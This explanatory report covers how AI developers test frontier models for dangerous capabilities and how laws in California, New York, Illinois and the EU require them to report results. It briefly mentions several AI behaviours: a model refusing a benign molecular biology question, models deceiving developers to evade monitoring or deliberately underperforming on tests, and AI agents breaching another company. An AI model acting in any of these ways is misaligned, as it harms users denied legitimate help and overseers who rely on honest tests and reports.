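# Mandatory reporting of AI safety test results as an accountability mechanism

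## What AI developers test before release and what they publish

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. They publish some of the results. For several years they did this only under their own policies, but since 2026 laws in some jurisdictions have also required it. Supporters of mandatory reporting expect that it will make developers answer to people outside the company, and that the tests will improve once outsiders can read about them.

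Developers usually describe a new model's tests and safeguards in a system card, which they publish with the model. Some companies call it a model card. These documents have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. About 45 of them cover weapons, cyberattacks and the risks of autonomous AI. Much of the rest covers honesty, the model's possible welfare, and its performance at coding and office work. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

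### Three ways to test for danger

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Developers use three main methods, and a full evaluation in biology often combines them.

The cheapest test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a developer can run on every new model to compare it with the previous one. The biology benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting problems in virology. Some benchmarks are small and custom-made, such as one described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis, with no published answers it could have memorized. Other benchmarks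 measure safeguards instead of ability. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models for several developers' releases, describes one in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). It has 542 prompts in three tiers of risk, and a well-guarded model should refuse the most hazardous ones and still answer the benign ones.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely, look for dangerous help that fixed questions would miss, and rate its answers. Their ratings are judgements that depend on who the specialists are and how much time they have.

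Trials with human participants measure what people can do with the model's help, ideally against a group working without it. Researchers call the difference "uplift". These trials come closest to measuring the main concern, which is what a person could achieve with a model rather than what the model knows, but they are slow and expensive.

The three methods can give different impressions of the same model. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 0.81 and 0.94 on two long, computer-graded virology tasks. More than a dozen experts who probed the model gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time but did not reliably supply new insights. In a trial where people drafted a virology protocol with the model's help, the drafts contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with the earlier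 Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The computer-graded scores alone would make the model look close to mastery, but the trial suggests that people using it still make several serious mistakes.

Developers need all three because the quick tests are no longer conclusive. In announcing the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company also supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

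### Claude Opus 5.5 from test to release

A test result has no practical effect until a developer compares it with its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability calls for. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence and found such thresholds in nine. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), began as a set of if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model passes a given level of ability.

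Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The company's RSP has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare expert talent needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company says this is because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

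Anthropic's next card, from November 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and includes some numbers behind this kind of judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a commentator who reviews each card as it comes out, quotes them. Anthropic had people work on research scenarios with a model's help, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days without it, and that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15. They also scored the resulting reports for feasibility, and no report from any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10.

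Saving more than a week of skilled work is a lot of help, but a plan that scores 3 for feasibility probably fails. In its account of the exercise, Anthropic stresses the newer model's poor judgement, saying it overrated the novelty of small variations and misjudged which technical details mattered. Because CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts, Anthropic could accept the large time saving and still place both models below the threshold. A threshold based on time saved might have led to a different conclusion.

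The wording of the threshold had changed shortly before. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that CB-2 once covered models that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons, but now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects that Anthropic presented the change in the system card as a clarification. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the RSP.

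The standard for judging the automation of AI research is closer to a numerical one. Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. METR (2026) had unpaid access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion, but METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Seven weeks later, Mowshowitz cited a new METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, which suggests that any margin below a doubling was thin.

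Anthropic treated the model as CB-1, so it applied the same expanded biology safeguards as on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards rely mainly on classifiers, small AI systems that screen for risky requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) explains that when a classifier flagged a request on Fable 5, an older and weaker model took over. At launch, this happened with almost every biology question, including harmless ones. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks and reported in August that it had cut these handovers by about 85%.

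Threshold decisions affect ordinary users. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher asked several models about a chemical method for removing human DNA from patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. A molecular biologist rated the best open-weight answer above Opus 5's. This is a single question, but it illustrates how a cautious reading of test results can deny users useful answers, and how little that caution achieves when a capable model without the same safeguards is easy to obtain.

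The last step is the decision to release. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set conditions for holding a model back, generally when it has dangerous abilities but adequate safeguards are not yet in place. Opus 5.5 met Anthropic's conditions for release, and the announcement, the card and METR's summary all came out on the same day. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), focuses on results meant for customers, such as 39 successes in 40 attempts to make a web app load faster, which have no safety threshold attached.

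Testing can also change a model before release. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the outer layer of classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one, and released the model on November 17. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have noticed no difference. But the inner layer of protection was weaker than in earlier models until SecureBio pointed it out.

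A system card describes a model's test results and safeguards at launch, but the safeguards keep changing afterwards. SecureBio began running its 542 prompts regularly in October 2026 and found that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign questions to 57% within a few weeks.

### What accountability means here

Scholars of public administration usually treat accountability as a relationship between someone who acts and someone entitled to an explanation. For an AI developer to be accountable, it must explain what it did and why, and someone else must have the information and competence to judge that explanation. The developer must also risk consequences, such as a fine, a delayed release, a lost contract or a damaged reputation.

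Anthropic clearly met the requirement to give an account of Opus 5.5 by naming its thresholds, giving its verdict on each and describing its reasons. It is less clear whether anyone could judge that account. Mowshowitz agreed that neither Opus 5.5's successor nor its test results warranted the CB-2 label, but he complained that Anthropic had never made clear what higher number would have triggered it, and he described the weighing of evidence in these cards as ultimately a matter of "vibes". A reader in that position can find the conclusion plausible, mostly because the last model caused no catastrophe and the new one is only somewhat better, but cannot derive it from the published results. As for consequences, a published disagreement does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything.

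### From model cards to statutes

The practice began in 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model, largely so that users could see how well it worked for different groups of people. Anthropic extended the practice to catastrophic risk in September 2023 with the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later, but by December 2025 METR could find only twelve published frameworks. In 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became the first statutes to require large developers to publish a safety framework. In February 2026, Anthropic turned some of its RSP commitments into public goals that it grades itself against,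 and promised a Risk Report every three to six months to explain how a model's abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together.

### What is in dispute

People in this debate disagree about what a duty to report adds, though hardly anyone thinks developers should test less. They disagree about whether outsiders can check the reports, whether reporting improves the tests, and whether anything happens when the reported results look bad.

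Those who favour publication as the main tool argue that disclosure costs little, and that researchers, journalists, customers and competitors will put pressure on developers once they can read the results. Advocates of independent checking reply that a developer's report on itself deserves little trust until an outside body has tested the model or audited the company's compliance. Others want developers to publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. They argue that readers can't judge how much danger remains from scores alone. Opponents of state reporting mandates contend that the rules vary between states and add cost and paperwork without making any model safer.

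## What laws and company policies require developers to report

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring some reporting on safety tests. California's law has applied since January 2026, and EU officials have been able to enforce theirs since August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three state laws require developers to publish a summary of their findings. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send much more evidence to a regulator, but the public's access is less certain.

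### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Three business groups objected to this division in a letter that appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's final debate. The groups cited China's DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model.

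The Act concerns only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition limits what a developer has to report. As worded, it covers a model that carries out a devastating cyberattack on its own but might not cover one that helps a human hacker carry out the same attack.

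A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how it sets its own capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models in-house. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now legally enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break.

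Companies can also change their frameworks. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and no official has to approve either. For example, Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. If that change was material, Anthropic owed the public a reason for it.

The test results themselves belong in the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large developer's report has to include summaries of four things:

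- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model

A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. Developers can publish it on release day, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, so outsiders may have no time to respond before customers get the model.

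The Act requires developers to report only "summaries". It does not specify a benchmark, score or pass mark, and developers do not have to describe how they ran a test or how the model compared with human experts. Lawmakers called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the Act's findings, but the California Legislature's analysts acknowledged that the bill does not set particular standards for what developers disclose.

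A compliant passage on biological weapons could therefore be very short. The developer might write that it assessed the model under its framework, that the model fell below the threshold for novel weapons, that one outside group took part, and that the usual safeguards were in place. A court might decide that this had too little detail to count as a summary of results, but the Act gives little guidance on how much is required. Anthropic's recent cards go well beyond this minimum by including expert ratings, counts of critical failures and feasibility scores. SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from dropping those numbers from its next card, unless the company had promised them in its framework and had not removed the promise.

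Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule matters most for tests involving biology and cyberattacks, where a detailed account could help an attacker. It has less effect on a company that publishes only a short summary, because the company doesn't have to explain details it never included.

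#### False statements and internal use

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they followed their framework. Late in the bill's passage, lawmakers added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

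The ban on false statements is much better suited to a company that knows about a bad result and hides it than to one that tests carelessly. If a developer's careless testing leads it to report that a model is below a threshold, and an outside group then shows that the model is well above it, the developer's statement was false. But the developer would have a good defence if it believed the statement and had used methods common in the industry. When a company hides a bad result, someone has to discover it, and a reader who sees only a summary probably won't. An employee might, and the Act protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, which may exclude some of the specialists whom companies hire to test their models.

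A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to someone outside the company. For models used internally, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

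This is a significant gap, because some of the risks that developers test for arise before release. For example, the research speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic came from AI used inside the company. A developer could use a powerful model in its own research for months, and the public in California would have no right to see the test results.

Bad test results do not count as incidents either. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and these can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid testing for deception, but it means the state learns of such findings mainly through the summaries.

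Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers face them. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. In the amendments of September 2025, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The business groups still considered $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

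### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. The definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk are the same in substance, as are the rules on redactions and false statements and the contents of the transparency report, which needs only summaries under both laws.

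Most of the differences make New York's version somewhat stricter than California's. In New York, a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects in its framework, while California requires only a description of its approach. The requirement for detail doesn't extend to test results. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

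New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by the developers. The office can write rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. It could in principle require developers to explain their test methods, or to publish certain results in a common format, without a new statute. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53's main definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

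Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The act has the same scope as the other two laws, requires the same four summaries, and includes New York's higher penalties for repeat violations. It also requires an annual outside audit, the first such requirement according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

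Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only its provisions on the framework and the audits set a later date. The requirements for transparency reports, summaries on internal use and incident reporting therefore apply from the start of 2027, as does the ban on false statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, places a disclosure requirement and the whistleblower protections in 2027, and the framework and audits in 2028. A reader of the summary could wrongly conclude that developers need not report any test results until 2028.

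Large developers should expect to owe Illinois their summaries from the start of 2027, even though the state does not require a framework until 2028. The summaries must cover assessments that a developer conducted under its framework, so a company without one could argue that it had nothing to summarise during 2027. That argument would help few companies, if any, because California already requires large developers to have a framework, and the Illinois definition is broad enough to include a document written for another state.

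Only Illinois requires developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier for researchers to collect reports from many companies and notice when a company changes its account. It will help less with comparing models, because the Act specifies no common set of tests or fields and two companies can file data on different benchmarks.

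The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. The laws will serve as one only as long as federal law does not preempt them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to meet these duties. The European Commission had independent experts draft the part on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The lead drafters expected this part to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the number of models above the threshold might reach the hundreds within a few years.

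The chapter covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do. Signatories must consider weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The entry on cyberattacks includes making attacks easier for humans to carry out, which the American definitions may leave out.

#### What a Model Report contains

Under Commitment 7, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the European AI Office before it puts a model on the market. On evaluations, the report must contain:

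- all results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- how the signatory conducted each evaluation, which tasks it involved and how it was scored
- how the signatory carried out elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or extra training
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist, and across versions of the model
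- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- what access and resources internal and outside evaluators had

The samples help officials find out why a model got its score. A model can do badly on a biology test because it lacks the knowledge, because it refused to answer, or because a software tool failed, and reading a few transcripts can show which. But five samples can miss a fault. If one affects one run in every ten, a random sample of five has only about a 41% chance of including it, though the AI Office can ask for more samples.

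In its Model Report, the signatory must also justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so a developer can report that a model fell below a threshold without explaining why that makes the model safe enough to release.

Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests. Evaluations must be rigorous enough for other researchers to reproduce, and their results must reasonably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, match what the relevant attackers could achieve, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Test teams must have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must take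 part unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the signatory searched early but found no one qualified.

Test teams also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. A shorter period is therefore not automatically a breach, but METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, which suggests how demanding the standard could be if officials applied it strictly.

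Like the state laws, the Code names no required benchmark and sets no pass mark. Signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable. What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time, so the AI Office needs staff who know the field well enough to judge whether a company has met that standard. When the Commission published the Code, the lead drafters urged it to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

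Signatories must update a Model Report after launch if something materially undermines their justification, such as a serious incident, new tools that make the model more capable, or evidence that an evaluation was misleading. They must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so discovering that an old test was misleading would not by itself require one.

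#### What reaches the public

Signatories send the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. They normally send it by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first.

The public gets much less than regulators do. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. This version needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish anything for a model similar to or safer than an earlier one. California's law is stronger here because it requires large developers to publish summaries for every new frontier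 model. The Code is preferable for giving regulators good evidence, but it is too secretive for anyone who expects journalists and researchers to put pressure on developers.

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as escalating steps that begin with document requests, where an incomplete or misleading answer can already lead to a fine.

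For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. The power to examine the model may affect the quality of reporting more than the fine does, because a company that knows officials can repeat its tests has a reason to report the results accurately. None of the three state laws gives an agency a comparable power.

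### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Companies' own policies still matter because they can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's main policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release. Its staff also prepare two more detailed documents for internal use, one on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and one on the model's safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both before recommending whether to release the model. OpenAI promised to publish its "findings", so it can decide how much of the underlying material to include.

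In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its official framework, and OpenAI has designated the new document as that framework. OpenAI could therefore probably break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without violating that part of SB 53. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to what OpenAI says about its risk management in either document. Other companies could separate their legal and voluntary commitments in the same way, so readers have to check which document a promise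 appears in to know whether it is enforceable.

Google DeepMind's published promise was narrower, at least in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company aimed to share information with the appropriate government authorities if it judged that a model had reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This commitment covered warning officials about alarming results, not publishing routine ones. California law now requires some routine publication. Google's revenue is far above the state's threshold, so it must publish the same four summaries as its competitors whenever it deploys a new model above the computing threshold.

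In its letter to California lawmakers supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that leading developers already followed most of the practices in the bill, but that competition could lead them to cut back on safety and disclosure unless the law held everyone to the same standard. Anthropic's own policy also calls for periodic Risk Reports.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the legal duties with OpenAI's promise to publish. The EU fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary.

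| Rules | What developers report | To whom | When | Detail on tests | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, summaries on internal use | The public; internal-use summaries go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report at or before deployment; internal use every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summaries of assessments and results | $1 million per violation |
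| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | The public; internal-use summaries go confidentially to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but the office must agree to any other internal-use schedule | Summaries; the office may add requirements | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | As in California, plus an audit report | The public; internal-use summaries go confidentially to the state emergency management agency | As in New York, with the agency's agreement; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Summaries in machine-readable form | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
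| EU Code of Practice | Model Report, with a shorter public version where necessary | The AI Office in full; the public in summary | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | All relevant results, methods, scoring and elicitation, with at least five samples per evaluation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
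| OpenAI's Preparedness policy | Findings on dangerous capabilities | The public | With each frontier model release | OpenAI decides | None under the policy itself |

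## The case for publication as the main tool

Supporters of publication argue that governments know too little about advanced AI to write detailed safety rules, so companies should first have to disclose what they know. California took this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He also sought advice on governing AI from the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

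In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state relies on developers' expertise because they understand their own models best, but requires them to publish what they find and makes sure that others can check it. The report did not endorse any bill, but SB 53 follows its reasoning closely.

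The paper argued that companies were disclosing much less than they could. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on openness. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards, and 15% for what happens once people use the models. The paper also favored publication over confidential reporting in many cases, because journalists, academics and citizens often notice harm before an understaffed agency does.

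Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53. If lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. A duty to disclose is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while leaving later choices open. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and expect California to strengthen outside evaluation.

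People who disagree about regulation in general can agree on requiring transparency. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a safety framework and a system card and to state that they were complying, and banning them from lying about compliance. It presented these as interim steps while researchers worked out better tests, which it thought could take months or years.

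Some supporters have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic already published most of what it proposed to require, so the rule would have burdened it little and its less open competitors more. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the 2026 Carnegie report, works at OpenAI. These interests don't discredit their arguments, but they are a reason to look closely at what the approach requires of developers.

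### How publication is meant to work

The first benefit is that published promises become enforceable, as they now are under SB 53. Anthropic added in 2025 that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Enforcement depends on someone noticing the breach and on how specific the promise is. A court can easily tell whether a company ran a test it had promised to run before release, but not whether it managed a risk "appropriately".

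A ban on false statements makes people more likely to report them. Existing whistleblower protections mostly cover violations of the law, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. Suppose a developer promises to test a model for help with biological weapons, skips the test to meet a launch date, and then states that it followed its framework. Without the ban, an employee who reported this might have no legal protection. With the ban, the company's statement is a violation, so the existing protections apply, though this helps only if an employee who knows the truth is willing to speak. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for the ban and said the ban would also direct enforcement at deliberate misconduct.

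Publication should also let people compare companies. If one developer reports a trial with human participants and another reports only a multiple-choice benchmark, journalists and large customers can ask the second why it did less. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to produce a "race to the top" in safety practices, provided someone also verifies the disclosures. The disclosures must also be similar enough to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for a federal law, objected that the blueprint's requirements, including comparable transparency reports, relied on unstated prerequisites.

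Published results are also meant for lawmakers. If several companies reported within a few months that their models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, a legislature could justify mandatory safeguards that would have seemed premature a year earlier. This depends on the important facts reaching lawmakers, and the early signs from incident reporting, a related duty, are discouraging. In 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies involved. Lawmakers would want to know about such incidents, but California's definition was too narrow to require a report of this one.

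Finally, a publication rule lets developers replace outdated tests with harder ones without waiting for a new law. Anthropic argued that evaluation methods become outdated within months, so a statute that named a benchmark would soon force companies to run a useless test. Its own experience supports this, since its models now pass most of its quick biology tests. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic praised the law for preserving the flexibility to change tests.

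But flexibility helps only if the developer wants a harder test. The same freedom lets a company drop a test that produces embarrassing results, or redefine a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2. It also makes companies harder to compare. Anthropic answered in 2025 that standards should start as light requirements and adapt as the industry and government agree on good practice. That is reasonable, but useful comparisons between companies would then come some years after the duty to publish.

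### What supporters say to their critics

Companies often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry is still so secretive that it could reveal much more before either problem became serious. A developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can describe a risk in general terms without giving the details of a specific weakness. Companies also already produce much of this information for internal use, so the extra cost of sharing it is low.

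Others worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and nothing changes. The California Report acknowledges that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. It recommends making information public, so that many groups can use it, and planning in advance how officials will analyse it and act on it. SB 53 makes information public but does much less to plan the official response, because it does not say what any official must do when a transparency report contains a worrying result.

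Some supporters would ask companies for more than test summaries but still leave readers to judge the material. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* proposes that companies share safety cases, without needing a regulator's approval, so that scientists and the public can evaluate them and give feedback.

Anthropic no longer thinks publication is enough. Its June 2026 framework for governments states that "transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI" (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would keep the duty to publish and add outside evaluation, penalties that rise with a company's revenue, and some way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models. It also calls for public risk reports that let a reader reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the company knows. The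 four summaries that SB 53 requires fall far short of that standard.

### The lessons of tobacco and oil

Because AI reporting laws are so new, much of the argument rests on examples from older industries. The California Report relies mainly on tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly cast doubt on the evidence. A 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the following 25 years. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly described such projections as speculative. The California Report cautions that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives.

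These cases show how much damage companies can do by hiding what they know, but not that a disclosure law would have prevented it. The first American rule on cigarettes was a disclosure rule, a one-line warning on the packet that tobacco companies had lobbied for in place of something stronger. In the report's success stories, which are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, governments set requirements for the product itself rather than requiring disclosure. The American road safety agency credits seat belts with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. A supporter of stricter AI regulation could use all three examples.

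Economists have measured the effects of publication more directly in restaurants and hospitals. The Volkswagen scandal shows that a company can learn to cheat on a test.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They combined inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital records, and compared Los Angeles with other parts of California. They also drew on differences in when cities within the county made the cards compulsory.

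Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared, and customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years, advocates of disclosure cited this as proof that a simple public grade could make people safer.

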